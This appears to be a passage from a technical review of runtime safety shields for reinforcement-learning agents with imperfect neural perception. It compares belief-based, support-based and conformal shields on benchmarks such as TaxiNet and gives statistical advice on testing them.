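Scarbro and Mangal consider this the strongest lightweight default in their benchmarks. It seems a good choice when the builder has plenty of labelled pictures and β isn't very close to 1.

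### Sampling many beliefs

Forward sampling replaces the envelope with a collection of individual beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal's version keeps up to 500 of them and draws 100 sets of error rates from the intervals at each step. The shield allows an action only if the action's lowest score among the sampled beliefs is at least β. This takes 21 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet and 384 milliseconds on the 344-state benchmark, where the envelope was impractical.

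Every sampled belief is possible under the intervals, so the samples lie inside the true set. Any error in their lowest score therefore makes it too high, which can make an action look safer than it is. Any error from the envelope makes the lowest score too low, so the shield is more cautious than necessary.

The error can be large. The earlier example has four equally likely states and an exact worst-case score of 0.556. If the shield draws each rate uniformly, only about 1 draw in 490 gives a score below 0.6. With 100 draws, a shield with β = 0.6 would find no such belief 81% of the time and would admit the action. Getting within 0.01 of the true minimum would take about 200,000 draws on average. More states make this harder, because more rates must be near their worst values at once.

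Sampling is of little use for short runs under the step-varying reading, because the backward calculation described earlier finds the exact worst case with very little computation.

Sampling is more useful under the fixed reading, which neither the envelope nor the backward calculation can represent. The shield can draw 500 complete tables of error rates before the run and update a separate belief with each one. At 9.4 microseconds each, this would take about 5 milliseconds per decision. If an action passes under all 500 tables, we can say with 95% confidence that it would fail under fewer than 0.6% of tables drawn the same way, though the true table could be one of those. This assumes that the history doesn't depend on the draws, which is only roughly true when the shield's decisions shape the history.

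### Tracking which states are possible

The support-based shield tracks only the support of the belief, which is the set of states the agent could be in. After each action and output, the new support contains every state that the agent could have reached from the old support and that could have produced the output. Computing this requires knowing which transitions and outputs are possible, but not how likely they are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines this shield with deep reinforcement learning.

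The safety requirement is also stricter, because the agent must have zero probability of ever entering a bad state and usually must reach a goal with probability 1. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) call a support winning if some policy meets this requirement from every belief with that support. The winning region is a set of such supports, and the shield allows an action only if every support that could result is also in the region.

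A shield that uses the winning region looks further ahead than a test with β = 1. In the earlier example with two doors, a table made for visible states marks both hidden states as safe. But a support that contains both states isn't winning if the agent can't find out which door is safe, so the shield blocks actions that lead to that support.

Computing the region before the run can be very slow. TaxiNet's 15 non-failure states have 32,767 non-empty subsets, and the 343 non-failure states of Scarbro and Mangal's largest benchmark have more than 10¹⁰³. Junges and colleagues avoid listing these subsets by using a solver for logical constraints. The solver searches for simple policies that depend only on the latest observation, then saves each one as a shortcut that later policies can use.

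One example is a small maze with three passages, where the goal is at the end of the middle passage and the other two end in traps. The cells halfway along the passages all look the same. An agent halfway along an outer passage has to go north to get out, but in the middle passage it has to go south, so no policy based only on the latest observation works. The solver first finds and saves a policy that works from the two ends of the connecting corridor. The agent can then go north and follow the saved policy. Every support that this method finds is winning, but it may miss other winning supports. The method can handle models with billions of supports.

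The guarantee covers runs of any length, whereas the bound (βγ)^H shrinks with every step. To reach the goal, the agent must keep trying every action the shield allows, and there is no limit on how long this takes. In tests by Carr and colleagues, an unshielded learning agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes across six simulated tasks, while the shielded agent never broke it. They also tried removing the shield during training, for cases where it is too strict. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations, and phasing it out led to 27.

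### Why tiny probabilities matter so much

Scarbro and Mangal point out that a support doesn't distinguish a state with probability 0.49 from one with probability 0.0001. This follows from requiring zero risk, because an action that fails in the unlikely state still has a positive probability of failure.

In the taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, suppose the plane is in the centre band and its nose points either left or right. Going straight is the only action allowed in both states. After two steps straight ahead, the plane is in the far-left band pointing left or the far-right band pointing right, and no single action is allowed in both states. Unless an output rules out one heading, the support isn't winning, so the shield allows no action even at the start. But if the nose points left with probability 0.9999, a single-belief shield with β = 0.95 would let the plane steer right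 and straighten up.

A neural network's outputs rarely rule out any state, and under the interval perception model they never do, because every output is possible in every state. A builder could treat outputs that never appeared in the data as impossible, but a new kind of error could then remove the true state from the support, and the guarantee would fail. Even with estimated rates, Scarbro and Mangal found no winning support on TaxiNet.

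Random motion can also make zero risk impossible. In the taxiing model of Scarbro and colleagues, any command has a small chance of turning the plane left. Two such turns in a row from a straight heading exceed the heading limit, so every policy has some risk of failure, even with perfect perception.

The support-based shield is a better fit for sensors that can rule states out entirely, such as a contact switch. It also suits long missions where the possible transitions are known but their probabilities aren't. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that can't. If the shield must also guarantee reaching a goal, the model must include exactly the transitions that can happen.

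### Computing the winning region in parts

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, make the support-based shield faster to compute by splitting the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a maze. Each part also includes the states just across its border, where the local model stops. The method computes a shield for each part, in parallel if possible. At runtime, it divides the current support among the parts and allows only the actions that all the relevant local shields allow.

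| Model | States | Whole model | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 grid | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, largest version | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept, largest version | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu report that solving a model in parts allows environments two orders of magnitude larger, but the sizes in their timing results suggest a smaller gain. In Intercept, the largest model solved in parts has about five times as many states as the largest solved whole.

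The combined shield provably keeps the agent out of bad states, but splitting the model can leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose the agent could be in either of two quadrants, and only "left" is safe in one while only "right" is safe in the other. Each local shield allows an action, but no action is allowed by both. A shield computed for the whole maze would have kept the agent out of this situation, but the local shields can't detect it in advance. The method is therefore safest for agents that can stop.

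### Predicting a set of states

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues changes the network's output instead of tracking a belief. The network outputs a set of states for each picture, and the shield allows an action only if the state-based table allows it in every state in the set. If the plane's nose points right and the set is {centre, right}, the shield allows the plane to go straight or steer left. If the set also includes the far-right band, the shield allows it only to steer left.

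Conformal prediction determines how large the set should be. In its simplest form, the builder runs the trained network on a separate batch of labelled pictures, called the calibration data. Each picture's error score is 1 minus the probability the network gave the true state. For a confidence level of 0.95, the builder picks a cut-off that about 95% of the scores don't exceed. For a new picture, the set includes every state for which 1 minus the network's probability doesn't exceed the cut-off. The set contains the true state with probability at least 0.95.

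This method needs no error rates, and it uses the network's confidence on each picture, which a confusion matrix discards. A blurred picture that lowers the network's confidence gets a larger set than a clear one, even if the top prediction is the same.

Unlike the belief-based shields, the conformal shield also works with a controller that has more information than the shield. If the set contains the true state, every action the shield admits is allowed in that state, so it doesn't matter which one the controller chooses.

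### Exchangeability and the missing guarantees

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration pictures and the new picture to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but pictures from a moving plane generally aren't, because each position depends on the one before and the mix of positions depends on the controller.

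The shield itself changes the mix of positions the plane visits. Suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time in the centre and 59% of the time near the edge. If 90% of the calibration pictures come from the centre, the average is 95%. If the shield then blocks so many steering commands that the plane spends 40% of its time near the edge, the average falls to 83%.

In their theory, Scarbro and colleagues assume that the calibration data come from an unshielded agent taking random actions. They suggest building a shield from these data, collecting new pictures while it runs, recalibrating and repeating. But each recalibration changes the shield, which changes the pictures again, and they leave to future work whether the procedure gives a guarantee.

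Calibrating each state separately would remove the dependence on the mix of states, but it needs much more data. At a confidence level of 0.995, the standard method requires at least 199 calibration pictures per state to exclude anything, or 2,985 for 15 states.

Scarbro and colleagues describe two guarantees that they would like to prove. The local guarantee is that, with at least the chosen confidence, an action allowed by the shield would leave the agent where some policy could keep the risk low if perception were perfect from then on. The global guarantee would limit the probability of failure over a whole run. They present the local guarantee as a property of the shield in the introduction, but leave both guarantees to future work in the theory section. Their only theorem about safety over a run covers agents with perfect perception.

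Even with exchangeability, the confidence level would have to be high to protect a whole run. At a confidence level of 0.995, each set misses the true state with probability at most 0.005, so the union bound limits the chance of any miss in 20 steps to 10%. At a level of 0.95, the bound is 100%, which gives no useful limit.

### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested the conformal shield on a simulated version of the taxiing problem, with a small wheeled robot in place of the plane. They placed the robot at random positions on a taxiway and collected 5,500 camera images, each labelled with one of the same 15 states. They used 60% of the images for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

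They estimated from the test images how often each true state produced each predicted set. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a model of the system, to find the chances of failing, getting stuck and finishing in runs of up to 30 steps. They compared confidence levels of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 with a baseline that used only the network's best guess and could never get stuck.

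Raising the confidence level made the robot fail less often but get stuck more often, because larger sets of possible states leave fewer actions that are safe in all of them. At 0.95, the robot rarely got stuck and was more likely to finish than with the baseline. At the two higher levels, it was less likely to finish, and it failed less partly because so many runs ended early. Making the state-based table stricter also increased the chance of getting stuck, and at a confidence level of 0.95 it reduced failures too.

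The small number of test images, 825 or about 55 per state, limits the precision of these results. A predicted set that occurs 1% of the time in some state had a 58% chance of never appearing in that state's data. The model also draws each set independently given the true state, so it leaves out errors that persist from one image to the next, such as those caused by shadows.

The conformal shield seems most useful when the network's confidence varies a lot between pictures and the machine can stop safely. To also use history, a builder could treat each predicted set as an output in the perception model, but there would be so many possible outputs that the error rates would be much harder to estimate.

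### The options compared

The times are Scarbro and Mangal's averages per decision on TaxiNet, where they reported a figure.

| Shield | Information kept | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-observation | Latest output | Score correct only if states are equally likely beforehand and rates are exact | Table lookup |
| Single-belief | One probability per state | Score correct if rates are exact | 9.4 microseconds |
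| Forward sampling | Up to 500 beliefs | None for the worst case | 21 milliseconds |
| Support-based | Set of possible states | Zero risk if the model includes every possible transition and output | Microseconds, after seconds to hours of preparation |
| Conformal | Set predicted from the latest picture | Set contains the true state at the chosen rate if pictures are exchangeable; no proof for whole runs | One network run and a few table lookups |
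| Belief envelope | Bounds on each state's probability | True score at least β if rates lie within the intervals | 83 milliseconds |

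## How the shields performed in tests

Scarbro and Mangal compared the shields in simulation on four benchmark problems. They adapted two of them, Obstacle and Refuel, from Carr and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Task | States | Outputs | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Keep a plane on the taxiway | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | Cross a grid without hitting obstacles | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
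| Refuel | Cross a grid without crashing or running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

The controller is a neural network trained without a shield over 500 practice runs, with a reward of 0.1 for each step it survived, 10 for finishing and −10 for failing. Its only input was the last ten outputs and actions. In the tests, the shield replaced any action it blocked with a random admissible one.

A run failed if the agent reached a failure state, got stuck if the shield allowed no action, and was safe if neither happened before the last step. Scarbro and Mangal did 200 runs for each combination of shield, threshold and type of error rates.

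### Random and adversarial error rates

In the random setting, the simulator drew new error rates from within the intervals at every step. This test is easier than it sounds because the draws are independent, so the outputs have the same probabilities as with a fixed table of average error rates. Those averages lie towards the middle of the intervals, fairly close to the estimates that the single-belief shield treats as exact.

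In the adversarial setting, a search looked for one fixed table within the intervals that made runs fail or get stuck most often. On most benchmarks, it ran for ten rounds, each scoring ten tables on five runs apiece, and after each round it picked new tables close to the worst ones. The search used the envelope shield wherever that shield could run, and the other shields were then tested on the same table.

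Five runs give a very rough score, and 500 runs in total are few for a TaxiNet table with 256 entries. On Obstacle, the search seems to have achieved nothing, since 86% of the envelope shield's runs at β = 0.95 failed or got stuck under both random and adversarial rates. The search also never varied the rates within a run, although the envelope guards against that. The adversarial results are therefore better read as results for a second set of plausible error rates than for the worst case.

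### The settings with the fewest failures

For each shield, Scarbro and Mangal picked the threshold with the lowest failure rate, using the stuck rate to break ties. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck.

| Shield | TaxiNet, random | TaxiNet, adversarial | Obstacle, random | Obstacle, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 27 / 34.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 7.5 / 78.5 |
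| Forward sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 34.5 / 22 | 8.5 / 86 | 8.5 / 79 |
| Single-belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 37.5 / 14 | 16 / 52.5 | 12 / 56.5 |
| Current-observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 2 / 98 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 3.5 / 96.5 | 1 / 99 | 2 / 98 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix tables, which also give confidence intervals. Some figures in the paper's text are different. For example, the text gives 3% failed and 85% stuck for the envelope on Obstacle.

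The last two shields had the lowest failure rates only because they stopped nearly every run, and neither completed a safe run on these two benchmarks. Among the other three, the envelope shield failed least often in all four columns. Its failure rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the single-belief shield's in three columns and 4.5 points lower in the fourth.

The evidence for this lead is moderate. On TaxiNet with random rates, the 95% confidence intervals are 20% to 32% for the envelope and 29% to 43% for the single belief. These intervals overlap, but a direct calculation puts the gap between 1 and 19 points, which excludes zero. On Obstacle, the gap is clear with random rates (4 to 17 points) but could be zero with adversarial ones. The envelope's lead over forward sampling could be due to chance in every column.

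These calculations also ignore that Scarbro and Mangal chose each threshold using the same runs they report, which favours thresholds that did well by chance. If three thresholds all had a true failure rate of 30% and each was tested on its own 200 independent runs, the lowest measured rate would average about 27%. Every shield had this advantage, so it distorts the individual rates more than the gaps between them.

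On Obstacle, much of the envelope's lead comes from ending runs early. With random rates, only 39 of its 200 runs didn't get stuck, and 11 of those failed (28%). Of the single-belief shield's 95 runs that didn't get stuck, 32 failed (34%). Counting only these runs isn't a fair measure of safety either, since the runs that get stuck may well be the most dangerous ones, but it shows how few runs the comparison is based on.

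The support-based shield had no winning support on TaxiNet, so it should have allowed no actions from the start, yet 9% of its runs failed with random rates. Some runs may have begun in the failure state. If the starting state was chosen uniformly from all 16, this would happen in 6.25% of runs, which is consistent with both the 9% and the 3.5% in the table. Every failure rate for TaxiNet would then include about six percentage points that no shield could have prevented. An assessor could check this in the archived code.

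The tables also have no row for the controller without a shield, so they don't show how many failures each shield prevented.

### Higher thresholds didn't always help

With random rates, the envelope shield did best on TaxiNet at β = 0.90. For the single-belief shield, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 reduced failed runs from 72 to 71 but increased stuck runs from 2 to 31.

Chance could explain some of this, but a stricter threshold can also cause failures. The shield replaces the controller's choice more often, and the replacement is random. Because the shield checks one action at a time, it can also block a slightly risky correction and leave only an action that passes now but leads to a worse state.

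### The settings with the most safe runs

The ranking changes at the threshold that gives the most safe runs. This table shows the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck or were safe.

| Shield | TaxiNet, random | TaxiNet, adversarial | Obstacle, random | Obstacle, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 35 / 9.5 / 55.5 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 | 19 / 49 / 32 |
| Forward sampling | 39 / 1 / 60 | 42.5 / 2.5 / 55 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 | 25 / 35.5 / 39.5 |
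| Single-belief | 36 / 1 / 63 | 38.5 / 1.5 / 60 | 30 / 28 / 42 | 25 / 29 / 46 |
| Current-observation | 64 / 0 / 36 | 69 / 0 / 31 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 | 9.5 / 76.5 / 14 |

The single-belief shield has the most safe runs in every column. It gets stuck much less often than the envelope shield but fails more often. The choice between them therefore depends on how bad a failure is compared with a stuck run.

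Suppose a safe run has a penalty of 0, a stuck run has a penalty of 1 and a failure has a penalty of r. On TaxiNet with random rates, the average penalty is 0.255r + 0.215 with the envelope shield and 0.36r + 0.01 with the single-belief shield, so the envelope is better if r is above about 2. But leaving the plane parked has a penalty of exactly 1 per run, which is lower than the envelope's average if r is above about 3.1. Of the settings in the two tables, the envelope is therefore the best choice only if a failure is two to three times as bad as a stuck run. On Obstacle with random rates, the range is about 2.7 to 3.5.

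The measured rates are uncertain, so these limits are rough, but for a real aircraft, leaving the taxiway is surely far more than three times as bad as stopping. On these numbers, no shield makes TaxiNet's network good enough to steer a plane. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the network's outputs leave too many positions plausible, and no shield can add information that the camera didn't provide.

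### CartPole and Refuel

Shields had little to improve on CartPole. Scarbro and Mangal deliberately made its perception worse, but it still has as many outputs as states, and a single output usually comes close to identifying the state. The envelope shield was too slow for the full set of tests. At their lowest-failure settings, the four shields that could run it never got stuck, and each failed in only one to six of 200 runs. These differences are too small to rank the shields.

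Refuel was far too large for the envelope, and its outputs hide the variables that show whether a crash or an empty tank is near. With random rates, the results for the other shields were:

| Shield | Fewest failures (failed / stuck / safe) | Most safe runs (failed / stuck / safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-belief | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
| Forward sampling | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
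| Current-observation | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

The simplest shield completed 97% of its runs safely at β = 0.5, where it never got stuck. It may have done well because it left a competent controller alone, but we can't tell without a test of the unshielded controller. At the same threshold, it had 2.5 more failures and 37.5 fewer stuck runs per 100 runs than the single-belief shield. It is the better choice unless a failure is at least 15 times as bad as getting stuck.

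### Certificates and observed safety

For the envelope shield, we can compare the whole-run certificate with the share of runs that didn't fail. This share includes stuck runs, because the simulation ends with the agent still in a safe state.

| Benchmark and error rates | β | Certificate | Runs without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random | 0.90 | 12% | 74.5% |
| TaxiNet, adversarial | 0.85 | 4% | 65% |
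| TaxiNet, adversarial | 0.95 | 36% | 73% |
| Obstacle, random | 0.80 | 0.4% | 79.5% |
| Obstacle, random | 0.95 | 28% | 94.5% |
| Obstacle, adversarial | 0.95 | 28% | 92.5% |

All the observed rates are well above the certificates, as they should be when the true error rates lie within the intervals. But the certificates are so low that this is only a weak test of the theory. On TaxiNet with random rates, for example, even the current-observation shield at β = 0.85 avoided failure in 36% of its runs, while an envelope shield with that threshold would have a certificate of 4%.

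The gap arises because most actions the shield admits are much less risky than the threshold permits. Over 20 steps, a constant risk of 1.5% per step would produce the first row's failure rate of 25.5%, while β = 0.90 permits a risk of 10% per step.

### Wider and narrower intervals

Scarbro and Mangal also varied the width of the intervals on TaxiNet, using eight error rates α from 0.01 to 0.30 and three thresholds. Changing β mattered more than changing α. These were the lowest-failure results at β = 0.9 with adversarial rates:

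| Shield | α | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief envelope | 0.025 | 27% | 19.5% | 53.5% |
| Forward sampling | 0.01 | 28.5% | 16.5% | 55% |
| Single-belief | 0.075 | 29.5% | 0.5% | 70% |

Here the envelope beat the single-belief shield by only five runs out of 200, which is well within chance, and the envelope got stuck in 38 more runs. Repeating the cost calculation with these figures shows that the envelope is not the best choice at any value of r. This is the study's strongest evidence for using the simpler shield.

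The single-belief shield doesn't use the intervals, so α can affect it only through the simulator, which takes its error rates from within them. In the main tests, it failed in 38.5% of adversarial runs with the same threshold. Part of the drop to 29.5% is probably luck, because 29.5% is the lowest of eight results.

For the same reason, the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of a more cautious shield. Widening the intervals makes the envelope more cautious and also gives the adversarial search a larger range of error rates. A cleaner experiment would keep the simulator's rates fixed and change only the shield's intervals. The true rates stayed within the intervals in this sweep and in every other test in the study, so the results don't show how the shields perform when the perception model is wrong.

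### How loose the envelope was

Over 200 runs on TaxiNet, the envelope's worst-case score for each action averaged 0.048 below the lowest score among sampled beliefs when the sampler drew new error rates at every step. The average gap was 0.063 when the sampler kept one table of error rates for the whole run.

Some gaps were much larger than these averages. With new rates at every step, the largest gap in a run had a median of 0.36, and in one run out of ten it was at least 0.98. In those runs, the envelope gave some action a score near zero even though the action scored close to 1 under every sampled belief, and one such step can leave the agent stuck.

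It is unclear how much of this comes from the envelope's box shape. Outputs that never appeared in the data can make the true worst case just as extreme, and random sampling would almost never find that case. The exact backward calculation described earlier would distinguish between the two explanations, and it needs little enough computation to run on all 200 histories.

### Time per decision

Scarbro and Mangal timed the belief update and the action check on a 48-core server processor. The times do not include the camera, the perception network or the controller.

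| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-belief | 9.4 µs | 31.6 µs | 32 µs | about 0.2 ms |
| Forward sampling | 21.2 ms | 67 ms | 7.1 ms | 383.9 ms |
| Belief envelope | 83.1 ms | 643.1 ms | Impractical | Infeasible |

The envelope shield took 83 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet, or about 12 decisions per second, which seems fast enough for a slowly taxiing plane. Obstacle has about three times as many states and took almost eight times as long. If the time kept growing with the number of states at that rate, a decision would take roughly 1.6 seconds on CartPole and 20 seconds on Refuel. The measured times are averages for one implementation, and the smaller linear programs and the halving method described earlier should be much faster.

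### The comparison with the conformal shield

For this comparison, Scarbro and Mangal kept the taxiing model and controller but replaced the perception data with simulated robot data from Scarbro and colleagues. For each true state, they sampled the network's best guess for the belief-based shields and then a matching set of states for the conformal shield, so both kinds of shield relied on the same network. The controller had learned with the original TaxiNet error rates, so it may have handled the new ones less well.

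With random rates, the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and were safe were:

| Shield | Fewest failures | Most safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5 / 85.5 / 2 | 75 / 0 / 25 |
| Belief envelope | 32 / 46 / 22 | 32 / 46 / 22 |
| Forward sampling | 48 / 26 / 26 | 50 / 21 / 29 |
| Single-belief | 47 / 15 / 38 | 47 / 15 / 38 |

The conformal shield blocked almost every run at a confidence level of 0.995 and let three quarters of them fail at 0.95. The adversarial results were similar. Scarbro and Mangal tested this shield at only three levels (0.95, 0.99 and 0.995), but tested the other shields at six values of β. A finer search might have found a better balance for the conformal shield.

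The stated sample size also looks wrong for part of this table. The paper reports 200 runs for every entry, but the confidence interval for the single-belief shield's 47% failure rate is 37% to 57%, which matches 100 runs. With 200 runs, it would be about 40% to 54%. The percentages for the belief-based shields are also all whole numbers, as they would be with 100 runs, while several of the conformal shield's end in .5. The belief-based results are therefore probably less precise than the stated sample size suggests.

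If a failure were more than about 1.8 times as bad as a stuck run, leaving the plane parked would be better than running it with any of these shields.

### Planning a test for a new system

Before the first run, a builder should define a failure, choose the length of a run, and decide how many times worse a failure is than a stuck run. If that number is r, a safe run can score 1, a stuck run 1 − 1/r, and a failure 0. With r = 10, a stuck run scores 0.9.

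The test should include three reference cases alongside the shields:

- The controller without a shield, to show how many failures the shield prevents and how many stuck runs it adds.
- The state-based shield with access to the true state, to show how much of the remaining risk comes from perception.
- A machine that never starts, which scores 1 − 1/r every time. A shield that scores less than this isn't worth using.

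The builder can choose β, or choose between shields, on one batch of runs, but should then measure the results on a fresh batch with that choice fixed. Repeating the tests with several trained controllers also helps, because a shield may work well with one controller and not another. Scarbro and colleagues tested three ways of choosing among the actions the shield allowed: the worst, a random one and the safest. Testing the worst action is especially useful because a trained controller may never try the dangerous actions that a shield lets through.

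### Comparing shields on the same random seeds

Comparing two failure rates takes many runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level requires about 356 independent trials per policy. For failure rates of 25.5% and 35.5%, the same chance requires about 330 runs per shield. With 200 runs per shield, as in Scarbro and Mangal's tests, the chance of detecting a difference of that size is only about 60%.

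Running both shields on the same random seeds can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tests an intervention on a robot this way, running each seed with and without the intervention. For a shield, the seed should fix the starting state and supply one random number for the motion and one for the perception output at every step. The two runs then stay identical until the shields first make different decisions.

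Only the pairs in which the two runs end differently provide evidence about which shield is better. McNemar's test asks whether these pairs favour one shield more often than a fair coin would. If m pairs differ and the less favoured shield wins k of them, the exact p-value is

p = 2 × Σ C(m, i) / 2ᵐ, where the sum runs over i from 0 to k.

Suppose 15 of 200 pairs fail only with shield A and 4 fail only with shield B. Then m = 19, k = 4, and p is about 0.019. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares two versions of a robot policy, uses this exact form when fewer than 25 pairs differ and an approximation otherwise.

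The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two runs in a pair differ. To detect the 10-point gap above, a builder would need about 334 pairs if the runs were unrelated and differed 43% of the time, or about 155 if they differed 20% of the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a similar example for robot hands, where 57 pairs are needed if 30% of them differ, but pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed if half of them differ.

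Runs that share a seed or a trained controller are not independent. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, each seed provides three pairs, so the bootstrap for the main results resamples whole seeds. A shield test with several controllers should likewise keep each controller's runs together when resampling.

### Stopping a test early

Simulated runs are usually quick, but tests on a real vehicle are slow, so a builder may want to stop once the result is clear. Applying an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a test for success-or-failure results that allows early stopping, and *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any score between 0 and 1.

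Snyder and colleagues' method keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, it multiplies the evidence by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy. The factor ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier results. The test declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20. This limits the false-positive rate to 5% because the evidence behaves like the balance of a gambler betting on the new policy. If the new policy is no better, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20.

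With ξ = 0.5, for example, a pair in which only the new shield's run is safe multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and the reverse result halves it. Eight wins in a row for the new shield would bring the evidence to 25.6 and end the test. On robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number in advance. The method accepts graded scores, so a builder can use it with the score based on r.

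### Testing rare failures and wrong assumptions

Showing a lower failure rate takes more test runs. If there are no failures, 59 independent runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but 2,995 are needed to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

In simulation, the builder should also record how often the shield admits an action that the state-based table forbids. This tests the per-action guarantee much more directly than counting failures does, and it reveals when the controller has information the shield lacks. The builder should time the slowest decisions on the machine's own hardware, since a shield that is fast on average can still miss a deadline.

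The test should also deliberately break the shield's assumptions. The builder can gradually raise the most dangerous error rates from the upper ends of their intervals and note where the failure rate becomes unacceptable. A separate test should replay recorded perception errors in their original order, so that errors caused by glare or shadows persist as they would on a real taxiway. Running the simpler shields through the same tests would show whether the envelope's extra caution helps when the intervals are wrong.
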